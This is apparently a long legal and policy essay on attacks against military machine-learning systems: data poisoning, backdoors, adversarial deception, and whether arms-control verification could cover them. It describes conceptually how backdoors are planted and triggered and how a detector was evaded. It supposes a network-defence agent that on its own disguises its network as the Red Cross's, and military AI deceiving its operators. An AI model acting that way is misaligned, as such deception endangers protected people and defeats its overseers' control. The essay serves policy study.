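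White, Kwik and Velenczei take a broader view in *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (Articles of War, 2026). They describe a convoy of unmanned vehicles that transmits humanitarian codes. An enemy surveillance system classifies the convoy as medical, and the enemy's weapons hold fire. The convoy then releases armed drones, which kill defenders. They consider this perfidy even though no human was deceived, because the signal produced the restraint that the law requires and the sender exploited it. If this didn't count as perfidy, an army that built its systems to spare ambulances would be easier to attack than one that didn't, and armies would have a reason to make their systems ignore protective signals.

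This is a persuasive account of the rule's purpose, but it fits the wording less well, since Article 37 of the Protocol refers to an adversary's "confidence" and to leading the adversary "to believe" something. The broader reading also leaves some cases open. If an attacker broadcasts what sounds like random noise but makes the enemy's model report a medical convoy, White, Kwik and Velenczei would treat this as equivalent to a false emblem, provided the attacker intended that result. But an attacker who only wants to avoid the label "tank" may be unable to know which label replaced it, as Kwik noted in 2024, and so may lack the necessary intent.

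Intent is even harder to find when software devises the deception. *Can AI Teach Itself to Abuse IHL-Protected Indicators?* (Kwik and Wiese, Articles of War, 2025) discusses agents that defend computer networks. Such an agent might, without being programmed to do so, disguise its network as the International Committee of the Red Cross's because it has calculated that law-abiding opponents will then leave it alone.

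Kwik also considers a pattern that makes a weapon falsely detect dozens of civilians on the roof of a military compound and call off its strike. Using real civilians to prevent a strike would be human shielding, which IHL forbids. Kwik is initially inclined to treat imaginary civilians differently, because the trick puts nobody in danger, but concedes that one could reasonably argue the opposite.

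### Poisoning before a war

These rules of war apply only once an armed conflict exists, but the best time to poison military data is while a rival is still building its systems. Suppose that agents of state B corrupt state A's training images in March, the two states go to war in October, and in November one of A's drones misidentifies a bus as a missile launcher and kills the passengers. In March, IHL does not apply, and the peacetime rules barely do because the corruption has had no visible effect. In November, A fired the weapon, so the main legal question is whether A checked its drone properly. If B had corrupted the same images after the war began, its act could have been an attack, provided that B could reasonably have expected the deaths.

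White's *Poisoned Wells Before The War* (Articles of War, 2026) argues that the main legal problem with data poisoning is that the law of war does not apply retroactively to poisoning done before a conflict, even if it causes harm later. White adds that poisoning differs from sabotaging a bridge or a fuel store because the damage can spread through data shared by civilian and military systems, and because the poisoning can be extremely difficult to remove from a trained model. Human rights law might restrain some poisoning that foreseeably affects civilians, but it has limited reach beyond a state's borders.

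The gap is narrower for backdoors than White's general description suggests. If B has planted a backdoor, it still has to present the trigger in November, which is an act in wartime and probably an attack under Kwik's test. The gap is widest when the poison works without any further action.

White proposes applying the Martens Clause, which first appeared in the Hague Convention of 1899, to data poisoning in peacetime. Under the clause, the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience still protect people in cases the treaties do not cover. White would consider whether the poisoner could foresee harm, whether civilians or humanitarian services depend on the data, and whether anyone could undo the damage. Poisoning a dataset that supports both hospitals and an army would look hard to justify on all three grounds.

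White acknowledges the main objections, which are that the clause is usually seen as part of the law of war and so does not apply in peacetime, that it contains no detailed rules, and that it does not help a victim identify the poisoner. White replies that its text refers to cases not covered by existing rules, and that the International Court of Justice relied on the clause in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons.

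That precedent gives limited support. The court used the clause to help show that the law of war applied to nuclear weapons, not to extend that law into peacetime. Even with the clause, the judges could not decide the hardest case, whether using nuclear weapons would be unlawful when a state's survival was at stake. The clause works better as an argument for a new rule than as a rule that a government could enforce now. Conti agrees that the law of war does not bind states at this stage, but recommends following its principles as a matter of policy.

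### Expert manuals and national positions

Expert manuals have done much to shape cyber law, although they are not legally binding. The NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE), which sponsored the Tallinn Manual, has invited experts to help write a third edition that reflects recent state practice. Opinio Juris' *Symposium on Cyber, International Law and Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (2026) previews a book from the centre's research on AI and cyber operations.

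The Lieber Institute's *Lieber Manual on International Law Applicable to Artificial Intelligence in Warfare* will be more directly relevant. Drafting began in January 2025. The institute expects the project to run into 2027, and the report of the Singapore workshop lists publication for 2028. Sean Watts, one of the project's leaders, told the workshop that vulnerabilities in AI systems were among the main problems under study. The manual will describe a range of reasonable views on existing law and will not try to create new rules, so it may set out the disagreements about poisoning without resolving them.

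Only states can make international law, and most have not published their own positions on cyber law. ComplexDiscovery's *Cyber Law Toolkit 2025 Update Strengthens Global Legal Framework for Cybersecurity* counted national positions from 35 states, as well as common positions from the African Union and the European Union. Kurosaki observes that the Five Eyes intelligence partners (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned of growing cyber capabilities in a June 2026 statement on AI but gave no legal basis for responding to attacks on AI infrastructure. Bobenrieth and Watts describe American guidance on wartime cyber operations below the level of an attack as thin and ambiguous, and argue that clearer statements would serve both the United States and international law.

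Four acts show how the rules apply in practice. The voluntary norms that states have agreed at the UN are a separate matter.

| Act | Position in law | What is disputed |
|---|---|---|
| **Evasion in battle** | A lawful ruse if it only hides a military target. Unlawful if the aim is to direct fire at civilians. | Whether foreseeable harm to civilians is enough to give the deceiver an attacker's duties; whether deceiving a machine with a false protected status can be perfidy |
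| **Peacetime poisoning of military data** | Rarely a use of force. Prohibited intervention if it is coercive. The law of war does not yet apply. | Whether secret sabotage can be coercive; whether a break-in alone violates sovereignty; whether the Martens Clause applies before a war |
| **Poisoning of public data** | No unauthorised access if the poisoner only publishes material. In war, an attack if the poisoner can expect death, injury or physical damage. | Whether data is an "object"; how remote the harm can be and still count as foreseeable |
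| **Backdoor in a commercial model** | Planting it in peacetime is rarely a use of force. Triggering it in war to cause death or damage is probably an attack, and the attacker may not aim it at civilians. | Whether a hidden flaw is already a loss of functionality; which rule, if any, applies when the model's own maker plants the backdoor |

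## What made nuclear arms control verifiable, and does any of it carry over?

Existing law leaves so much about these attacks in dispute that governments wanting a clear limit would have to negotiate one. The usual model is nuclear arms control, because the United States and the Soviet Union limited their most dangerous weapons while deeply distrusting each other. Most of the limits were on things that each side could count from a distance or measure on a visit.

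### What the treaties counted

The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (ABM Treaty, 1972) restricted American and Soviet defences against incoming nuclear missiles. Each country could put up to 100 interceptor missiles on 100 launchers around its capital, and its radars there had to fit within six sites, each no more than three kilometres across. Each could also defend a second area, around missile silos, until a 1974 protocol limited them to one area. The launchers and radars were large, stood in the open and took a long time to build, so each side could count them by satellite.

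The treaties call such satellites "national technical means" of verification. Gleason and Riesbeck (2020), writing for the Aerospace Corporation, which advises the US government on space, point out that no arms control treaty has ever defined the term. The vagueness protected intelligence sources, kept potential cheaters unsure what the other side could see, and left room for new technology.

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads on no more than 700 missiles and bombers (Los Angeles Times, *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed*, 2026). The Deep Cuts Commission's *The Uncertain Future of New START* (2023) judged that satellites and similar means could probably count missiles, launchers and bombers with fairly high confidence. Warheads are harder to count because one missile can carry several under its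 nose cone, so the treaty relied on notifications and on-site inspections. An earlier treaty, START I, went further. Inspectors from the other country stayed at certain facilities around the clock and checked every vehicle and container large enough to hold a restricted item (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, *Governing dual-use technologies*, 2024).

In countries without nuclear weapons, verification mainly tracks fissile material, the plutonium or enriched uranium that a bomb needs. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites and reports suspected breaches, which can reach the UN Security Council. It can miss breaches, however. An exiled opposition group exposed Iran's secret programme in 2002, and inspectors confirmed the violation only afterwards.

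Seismometers can detect underground nuclear tests from vibrations in the ground. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited such tests by the United States and the Soviet Union to 150 kilotons. The Arms Control Association lists the treaty's checks as seismic monitoring, on-site inspections and hydrodynamic measurement, which estimates an explosion's size from the shock wave in the surrounding rock. The treaty did not take effect until 1990, after the two countries had tried out each other's measuring methods in joint experiments, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017).

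### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963, when the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests, seismometers could not always tell a small underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven.

Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that neither side's number of visits came from an instrument. Each reflected how much doubt a government was willing to accept, and the Soviets also had reason to see extra visits as opportunities for spying. Opponents of a ban pointed out that a state could muffle a test by setting it off in a large underground cavity. This was possible but difficult, and people who agreed on the physics still disagreed about whether the risk was tolerable. The talks on a complete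 ban failed, and the treaty signed later that year left out underground tests.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that seismometers record 100 ambiguous tremors in a year and one is a secret test. If inspectors choose sites at random, the three visits in the Soviet offer have a 3 percent chance of finding it, and the seven in the American offer have a 7 percent chance. If other clues narrow the list to ten tremors, the chances rise to 30 and 70 percent. A state that tested once a year for four years would then face a 76 percent chance of getting caught under the Soviet offer (1 − 0.7⁴) and a 99 percent chance under the American one (1 − 0.3⁴). The example suggests that narrowing the list, for instance with better seismometers, could have helped more than four extra visits.

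The same approach works badly for failures of machine learning systems. In the earlier forensic example, a test flagged about 59 failures a year, of which 9 were attacks. Inspecting seven of those 59 at random would turn up about one attack on average. The inspectors might not recognise it, because a poisoned model may look like one that simply learned badly, whereas a nuclear explosion leaves radioactive traces. Inspectors can also locate a tremor, but a failure shows up in the victim's own system, so they would not know which country to visit.

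### Telling two missiles apart

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the longer-range SS-25, which looked the same from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors used radiation detectors to tell them apart. Warheads give off neutrons that pass through the missile's casing, and the SS-20's three warheads produced a different reading from the SS-25's single warhead.

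The inspectors could identify the missile without opening it, and they learned little about how its warheads worked. Daley calls this "filterability", meaning that an inspection can show whether a state is complying without revealing its other secrets. Filterability would greatly ease the problem Coe and Vaynman identified, that inspections strong enough to catch cheating also expose too much.

Neutron readings could distinguish the banned missile from the permitted one because the two differed physically. A comparable measurement is unlikely for attacks on machine learning, because a backdoored model that a laboratory built to test its defences can be identical to one it built for sabotage.

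### Feature by feature

| Feature | Nuclear weapons | Attacks on machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| **Physical signature** | Silos, bombers, tremors, radiation | Code has almost none; paint and published pages are visible |
| **Number of holders** | Nine states | Almost anyone for simple attacks; few can reach closed military systems |
| **Cost** | Billions of dollars for an arsenal | As little as $60 to poison part of a public dataset; much more for a closed system |
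| **Civilian uses** | Reactors share materials with bombs, but warheads have almost no civilian use | Security testing uses the same methods |
| **Effect of revealing the weapon** | It still works | The target can often retrain or block it |
| **Speed of change** | Years or decades | Days for a new pattern, months for a new model |
| **Certainty of effect** | High | Often unknown until use |
| **Clarity of authorship** | Usually clear for a missile, which has a visible launch point | Often unclear, and the victim may not know that an attack took place |

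The cost of an attack and the number of actors able to carry one out matter less than one might expect. Amateurs can post false articles, but an agreement to protect closed military systems would mainly need to bind the few states able to break into them. Uncertainty about an attack's effects could even make restraint easier, since a state gives up less by renouncing a weapon that may not work.

Attacks on machine learning systems lack the physical signature of nuclear weapons, which matters because an arms control agreement needs something to count. Even if a state truthfully declared that it had 40 attacks, the number would mean little because its engineers could write another in an afternoon. Disclosure is also a problem, because a missile still works after inspectors have seen it, while an attack on a model often stops working once disclosed. If someone does discover a violation, responding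 is difficult when it is unclear who wrote the attack.

Civilian use makes these problems worse, but it does not by itself rule out verification. The IAEA can inspect the nuclear power industry because uranium and plutonium are physical materials that inspectors can measure and track.

Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American national laboratory, take three further contrasts between nuclear weapons and AI in general from an article by Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison. Governments led the development of nuclear weapons, whereas private companies lead in AI. AI is digital and needs less specialised infrastructure. It also changes faster than diplomats can negotiate. The first contrast also affects the investigation of attacks, because companies rather than governments would hold much of the evidence of an attack on a commercial model.

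### A ban on interfering with monitoring

Cold War negotiators also tried to stop states from blinding the equipment that checked their compliance, a problem much closer to attacks on machine learning. In Article XII of the ABM Treaty, each country agreed to check compliance with its own national technical means, not to interfere with the other's, and not to deliberately hide things from them.

Suppose state A uses a learned model to find state B's missile silos in satellite photographs. If B corrupts the training images, it has arguably interfered with A's means of verification. If B paints patterns on the silos so that the model misses them, this looks like deliberate concealment, whether or not a human analyst would spot the silos. Stealing a copy of the model probably breaks neither the rule against interference nor the rule against concealment, because A's model still works.

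This reading works only if the software that interprets the photographs counts as part of the means of verification. That term was left undefined partly to allow for new technology, which supports the reading. But the 1972 negotiators were thinking of satellites, and nobody has tested whether their words cover a training dataset.

The clause also protected only equipment used to verify compliance with the treaty. Gleason and Riesbeck write that in practice the United States and Russia extended it to all of each other's military and intelligence satellites. The clause would still not cover a drone that looks for tanks.

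Article XIII of the ABM Treaty also set up a commission where the two sides could raise "unintended interference" with monitoring. A similar commission would be useful if one state poisoned public images for some other purpose and unknowingly damaged another's monitoring software. The affected state could raise the matter without first proving that the damage was intentional.

The Soviet Union gradually accepted the use of satellites to check treaties. In 1962 it proposed a UN declaration against spying from space, and some Soviet officials still objected to American satellites in the late 1970s. It tolerated them for checking treaties because it used its own satellites for the same purpose. The same interest could apply to monitoring software, since a state that fears a surprise attack is safer if its rival can see that the state is not preparing one itself.

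The ABM Treaty's ban on interfering with verification ended when the United States withdrew in June 2002, as *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)* records. New START contained nearly the same ban, which ended when that treaty expired in February 2026, as CSIS's *A New Era* notes. Narrower bans appear to survive in the Threshold Test Ban Treaty and a companion 1976 treaty on peaceful nuclear explosions. They protect the equipment used to verify those two treaties, so poisoning a model that estimates the size of a test might breach them, but they would not protect a model that counts silos.

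In 2020 Gleason and Riesbeck examined what might happen without New START. They expected that even if both sides informally kept up their restraint, officers would turn to interference more readily in a crisis, because military lawyers would no longer object that it broke a treaty. One of their scenarios is a separate US–Russian agreement that only bans interference. It could be a non-binding memorandum, which would not need US Senate approval.

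### Signs of interference with missile warning

A second Cold War text still in force is the agreement on measures to reduce the risk of nuclear war, which the two countries signed on 30 September 1971. *Садитесь, тройка!*, an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, describes it as one of several surviving agreements meant to prevent miscalculation without limiting arsenals. Article 3 requires each side to notify the other immediately if its warning systems detect unidentified objects, or if there are "signs of interference with these systems or with related communications facilities". This duty applies only if the event could create a risk of nuclear war between them.

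This wording covers attacks on machine learning more easily than the ABM clause does. It refers to warning systems in general rather than to radars or satellites, so a model that detects launches should count as part of one. A state must also report signs of interference even if it has no proof and does not know who was responsible. In the earlier example, where state A's model reports launches that its radar cannot detect, A would have to tell B if it found signs of tampering, and B would then understand why A's forces were on alert.

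The agreement requires its parties to report interference but does not prohibit interference. An untriggered backdoor gives no sign of its presence, so there would be nothing to report. A government might also hesitate to admit to a rival that its missile warning was unreliable. China, whose arsenal is growing quickly, is not a party.

A Soviet false alarm in September 1983 shows how much a duty to notify depends on the state concerned. Satellites and computers reported five American missiles, but the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report false. The system had mistaken sunlight on clouds for launches. Although the 1971 agreement already applied, there is no public sign that Moscow told Washington at the time, and the incident became widely known only in the 1990s.

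### After New START

New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the American and Russian arsenals without binding limits for the first time in more than half a century. Inspections had stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023. Wasil and colleagues report that Vladimir Putin's main stated reason was Western support for Ukraine.

Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same. President Trump did not accept and wanted a new treaty that included China, which refused. According to the Los Angeles Times, China's arsenal had grown from 200 warheads in 2020 to more than 600.

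The leaders of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that their joint statement set out no steps towards limits, and that Xi Jinping did not repeat China's usual condition that Russia and the United States first make deep cuts. The omission may be a sign that China's position is changing, but it does not commit China to anything.

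The two sides of New START could count each other's weapons, but that could not save the treaty once the governments no longer wanted it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections Without Inspectors* proposes replacing on-site visits with satellites and some cooperation from the country being watched. This could work for missiles, which are visible from space, but it has no obvious counterpart for poisoned data.

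Many arms control agreements never had inspections. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues used an Uppsala University database to sort 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 by how compliance was overseen. At the strictest level, an independent body checks compliance. Below that, states report on themselves or only consult each other when concerns arise. Nearly 40 percent of the agreements had no oversight at all. Seventeen agreements with independent verification date from the 1990s, and none from the 2000s.

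The analysis came from a two-day research event, and it counts agreements without measuring how well they worked. The 40 percent figure therefore shows that states often sign agreements without checks, but not that such agreements fail. Wan and colleagues say that verification requires mutual trust at a time of high mutual vulnerability. They also say that the most durable systems arose when adversaries had everything to lose from undetected cheating and no other way to detect it. The second explanation fits the Cold War better, because the two sides lacked trust. It also suggests that states would accept checks most readily for attacks on nuclear warning systems, where the case for restraint is already strongest.

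### Can researchers supply the missing tools?

Fujimoto and Benz accept that nobody can currently verify what a military AI system will do, and they urge AI researchers to build tools that could. They want rivals to agree which parts of a system, such as its parameters, training data or logs, inspectors could see without exposing other secrets. They also propose monitoring the computing power used for military AI and testing whether it predicts how dangerous the resulting systems are.

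The proposed measures mainly address the risk that military AI escalates a conflict or deceives its operators, rather than the risk of attacks on the AI itself. Of these, access to training records would help most against such attacks, though it would expose secrets.

They defend the nuclear comparison partly because the dangers are of a similar scale and partly because rival superpowers have a long record of verified agreements. Few of the attacks discussed here are dangerous on that scale. Their section on opposing views offers a closer parallel, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. Biological research involves many companies and governments, its methods have spread around the world, and the same work can serve medicine or weapons. Daley gives the example of a fermenter, which can make beer, vaccines or biological agents. The convention has no formal inspections, and the Soviet Union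 ran a secret weapons programme until defectors exposed it.

Daley, writing about how to monitor large AI training runs, calls the analogy with arms control "methodological, not strategic". Some nuclear agreements worked because both sides accepted that neither could escape destruction, and a race for a lasting lead in AI may provide no such reason for restraint. Daley still thinks arms control offers useful ways to reason about what inspectors can see and what their visits give away. This distinction also fits attacks on machine learning well, except for attacks on nuclear warning systems, where some of the strategic logic behind nuclear agreements still applies.

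Joint testing may be the most transferable practice. A group of scientists from many countries spent two decades developing methods that later became part of the verification system for the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests. Daley wants much shorter cycles for AI, starting with parallel national or unofficial exercises. For attacks on machine learning, two countries could plant backdoors in ordinary public models, exchange the models, and measure how many backdoors each side finds and how often it raises a false alarm. Neither country would have to reveal a military system.

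Such tests would help an attacker more than the seismic experiments helped states that wanted to cheat. A government that knows exactly how a seismometer works still has to hide a large explosion in solid rock. Backdoor detectors are easier to evade. Khilar's stopped working once the attacker knew where it looked, so the two countries would have to keep developing new detectors.

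## What could a treaty on these attacks prohibit?

Better detectors would help an agreement only once states had decided what to forbid. They could ban research on attacks, possession of the means to carry them out, or any use of them. A narrower treaty could ban attacks on listed targets, such as nuclear command systems, hospitals and power grids, or ban the poisoning of data and models that many countries share. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023) offers a standard for judging such proposals, drawn from past attempts to limit weapons.

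A treaty limit on these attacks depends on whether states want it and whether they can keep to it. States weigh how horrible a weapon seems against how useful it is, and usefulness tends to matter more. Nuclear weapons cause far more suffering than chemical ones, yet most states have given up chemical weapons while the nuclear powers keep their nuclear weapons. Whether a limit lasts depends on how clear the rule is, whether armed forces can obey it, whether other states can check compliance, and how many states have to join.

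In war, countries comply with limits on weapons in large part because they fear retaliation. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (CNAS, 2022), an earlier study by Scharre and Lamberth, gives the example of a bayonet with a saw-toothed edge. Germany withdrew it during the First World War after reports that British and French troops were torturing and killing soldiers who carried it.

Attacks on machine learning are rarely horrible in themselves. Governments would worry more about particular consequences, such as a warning model that misses a missile launch, so whether they want a limit will depend more on the target than on the method. Lamberth and Scharre also observe that states unsure of a new technology's value tend to keep the option of using it. States may therefore not find these attacks easier to give up just because they are unreliable. The table applies the yardstick to the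 five bans.

| Ban on | Can states define it? | Would others notice a breach? | Who gains by cheating? | Who would sign? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Research** | Hardly, since defenders do the same work | Almost never | Any state with a secret laboratory | Mostly states with little AI research |
| **Possession** | Yes, by intended purpose | Rarely | States with strong intelligence services | Perhaps many, if security testing stays legal |
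| **Any use** | Partly, since it overlaps with camouflage | Paint yes, backdoors rarely | States that rely little on military AI themselves | Few states that are at war or expect to be |
| **Use against listed targets** | Yes, unless the target shares data with other systems | Sometimes, after the damage | A state planning a surprise attack | Perhaps the nuclear powers for warning systems, and many states for hospitals |
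| **Poisoning shared data or models** | Yes for backdoors, poorly for false articles | Public text leaves traces, but its author may be unclear | States whose developers use other data | States that depend on shared models |

### Defining the weapon by its purpose

A research ban would mostly hurt the states that complied with it. They could no longer test their own systems, so a state that kept a secret laboratory would face weaker defences elsewhere. A ban on possession would need a way to tell an attacker's tools from a tester's.

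Negotiators faced the same difficulty with chemicals. Chlorine disinfects drinking water, but armies used it as a poison gas in the First World War. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 therefore treats every toxic chemical as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, farming, medicine, research or protection against chemical weapons. The types and quantities must also fit that purpose. Testing gas masks could justify holding a few grams of sarin, but not hundreds of tonnes.

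A definition by purpose also covers methods that nobody has thought of yet. Before the First World War, states had banned poison gas only when projectiles released it. Lamberth and Scharre point out that Germany's first large chlorine attack, at Ypres in 1915, complied with that wording because German troops released the gas from canisters. A treaty that banned only "poisoning training data" would have a similar gap, since an attacker could alter a model's parameters directly.

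A treaty could ban any input, data or model that its maker intends to use to corrupt another state's systems, while exempting research and protection. For example, a laboratory might slightly alter a photograph of an ambulance so that a model labels it "tank". The image would be lawful if the staff made it to test their own model, but would count as a weapon if they made it to send to a foreign army's surveillance system. This definition handles both cases sensibly and lets security research continue.

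A ban based on purpose works less well when an inspector finds an altered image on a computer. With chemicals, quantity is evidence of intent, but a laboratory that trains models to resist deception may produce millions of altered images, while an attacker may need only one. The model the staff tested the images on is a better clue, but not proof. The maker's purpose can also change without any change to the file, whereas a state that wants to use a stock of chemicals in war still has to load it into shells or bombs.

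A state could also change its software as soon as inspectors left. Lamberth and Scharre suggest devices that monitor software continuously, or chips that hold approved code nobody can rewrite. These measures suit limits on what a weapon may do by itself, but they would do little to control an attacker's tools, which could be on any laptop.

A ban can hold without inspectors if states do not much want the weapon. A 1995 protocol forbids the use of lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, and it has held so far. The CNAS study attributes this partly to the protocol's narrow scope, which still lets armies use lasers that dazzle people temporarily. A ban on only the worst attacks on machine learning would likewise let armies keep using paint and decoys.

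### When does cheating pay?

A ban on any use of these attacks would cover stripes painted on trucks to fool drones, and few armies would accept such a ban. Before the First World War, maritime law required submarines to surface and warn merchant ships before sinking them. Germany tried to comply at first, according to Lamberth and Scharre, but surfaced submarines were vulnerable even to lightly armed merchant ships. An army that keeps losing trucks to drones would have as strong a reason as Germany had to break a rule against stripes. Its soldiers, like the crews who lay tyres on Russian bombers, might not know whether they were breaking it.

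For secret attacks, the temptation depends on the chance of getting caught. Let G be the gain from an attack that nobody detects, L the loss if other states detect it, and p the chance of detection. On average, cheating yields

(1 − p) × G − p × L

which is positive when p is below G / (G + L). If G is 10 and L is 30, cheating pays whenever the chance of detection is below 25 percent. These numbers, like the others in this example, are invented.

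Detecting an attack on a model takes three steps. The victim has to notice that somebody caused the failure, identify the attacker, and convince other governments. If each step succeeds half the time, the chance that all three succeed is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5 percent. The cheater then gains 5 on average, so the ban does not deter anyone who reasons this way.

False accusations weaken the ban further. If an honest state has a 10 percent chance of wrongly receiving the penalty of 30, it loses 3 on average. Cheating is then the better choice whenever the chance of detection is below 32.5 percent.

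What a state would gain or lose by breaking a ban depends on which targets the ban covers. A state that does not plan to strike first gains little from corrupting a rival's missile warning system, and discovery could provoke a nuclear alert. Corrupting a hospital's software would bring even less benefit and would outrage other governments. A state has more to gain from attacking a power grid, because cutting an enemy's electricity in wartime can bring a large military advantage.

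| Target | Gain if undetected | Loss if detected | Cheating pays if the chance of detection is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Any system** | 10 | 30 | 25% |
| **Nuclear warning** | 4 | 60 | 6% |
| **Hospital** | 1 | 40 | 2% |
| **Power grid in peacetime** | 10 | 40 | 20% |
| **Power grid in wartime** | 30 | 40 | 43% |

At the same 12.5 percent chance of detection, a state would no longer gain by cheating on a ban covering warning systems or hospitals, but would still gain by cheating on one covering power grids. Choosing the right targets for a ban can therefore deter cheating as much as better inspection. This result is least certain for nuclear warning systems. The chance of discovering a backdoor that nobody has triggered may be well below 6 percent. A state planning a first strike might also value a blinded warning system at 200 rather than 4, and would then cheat at any chance of detection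 below 77 percent. The ban would restrain cautious governments and reassure their rivals, but it would do little to stop an aggressor.

Rules that limit which targets may be attacked also have a poor record in war. Lamberth and Scharre find that complete bans on a weapon have generally held better than rules that allow it in some circumstances. In the Second World War, Germany and Britain at first bombed only military targets, until German aircraft strayed off course in August 1940 and hit central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in return, and the restraint collapsed. Similarly, data poisoned to disrupt a rival's tank-spotting software could accidentally end up in its warning model. The rival could prevent this by naming the datasets its warning system uses, but an attacker would then know which data to poison.

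A ban on poisoning shared data and models would avoid the need for such a list. Backdoors in widely used models are the easiest to define, because few people have an honest reason to hide a trigger in software that others will rely on. A company that uses one as a signature could declare it. False articles are harder to define, since the publisher can call them opinions. Cheaters would probably gain less too, because their own developers may train on the same web pages or build on the same free models. A treaty between governments would still not cover private attackers.

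### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, is an example of a ban without inspections. It forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile biological agents of types and in quantities that have no peaceful or protective justification. A state that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

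The Soviet Union helped to draft the treaty and then expanded its secret biological weapons programme, partly through Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug developer and employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat. The United States raised suspicions in 1980 but could not prove them. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the institutes, defected to Britain in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

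The Soviet Union lost little from the suspicions of 1980 because L, the loss in the payoff example, depends on proof. If L falls from 30 to 5, a state gains on average by cheating whenever the chance of detection is below 67 percent. American secrecy also did harm. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, later wrote that Soviet officials had assumed the Americans were cheating too.

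The Biological Weapons Convention still achieved something. More than 180 states have joined, and no government today openly claims a right to biological weapons. The Soviet Union went to great trouble to hide its programme, which suggests that it feared the consequences of an open breach, and the treaty gave other governments a standard by which to condemn it. It is uncertain how much of the restraint comes from the treaty, because the United States had already renounced biological weapons in 1969, before the treaty existed, and many military officers doubted their value in battle.

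A similar treaty on machine learning would be less likely to expose a cheater. A programme to plant backdoors could employ only a few dozen people, leaving fewer potential defectors, and an escaped backdoor would not cause a cluster of deaths downwind of a laboratory. The treaty could probably offer at most a clear rule and a stigma for anyone who breaks it. Those would have some value if the ban covered attacks that most governments have little wish to carry out.

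### The case against a treaty

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) reject agreements on AI altogether in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, published by the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank. They argue that courts would make the United States obey a treaty while China's leaders would ignore it. They also argue that China trails in several areas of AI, so rules that slow everyone down would help it catch up.

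They consider verification nearly impossible, because the same model can draft a legal brief or a fraudulent email, and inspectors would have nothing to count. They add that treaties with the Soviet Union reduced what the United States could learn about the weapons concerned, while a rival that cheated kept learning. They propose that the United States instead deny its rivals advanced chips, manufacturing tools and expertise.

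These arguments weigh heavily against a ban on research, which would leave honest defenders ignorant of the attacks they face. Dodge and Hochberg also recall that other governments knew Germany was breaking the Treaty of Versailles and did nothing. However good detection is, a state that expects no response has little to lose by cheating.

Their case is weaker against narrow bans, which they do not discuss. Withholding chips does not prevent an attack that runs on a free online computer. They also portray America as law-abiding, which is hard to reconcile with Conti's argument that American law already permits covert poisoning. They predict that China will join an agreement only if it expects a comparative advantage, but a state can also join because it fears the same accident as its rival, as with agreements on missile warning.

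### What the autonomous-weapons talks suggest

The nearest comparable negotiations concern autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. The 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons hold these talks in Geneva and decide by consensus, so any party can block a text. The convention includes a ban on blinding lasers.

The United States prefers something closer to guidelines because it holds that international humanitarian law already governs warfare, according to *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026). Russia, India and Turkey support this position. *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* (IBTimes UK) reports that the United States proposed spending five years drafting non-binding guidelines. The American argument is weaker for attacks on machine learning, because humanitarian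 law does not apply to poisoning before a war and lawyers disagree about who is responsible for a deceived weapon.

A group of experts finished a report in September 2026 after three years of work. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) criticises the United States and Russia for insisting on changes that removed references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The final text still affirms that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement. According to a Washington Post investigation summarised in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*, the two delegations also struck out a requirement for people to review targets selected by AI.

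Some of these deletions matter for attacks on machine learning. A reliability rule would have given states a reason to make their weapons harder to deceive. A traceability rule would have left records to help investigators determine whether a failure was an accident.

In November the parties had to decide whether to negotiate a treaty. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text changed during the last night. A clear majority had backed negotiations on a binding protocol by 2028, but Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" and reportedly also objected to "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30 in the morning "negotiate" had been replaced with "elaborate" and the other phrase had been cut. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but news agencies reported the same outcome.

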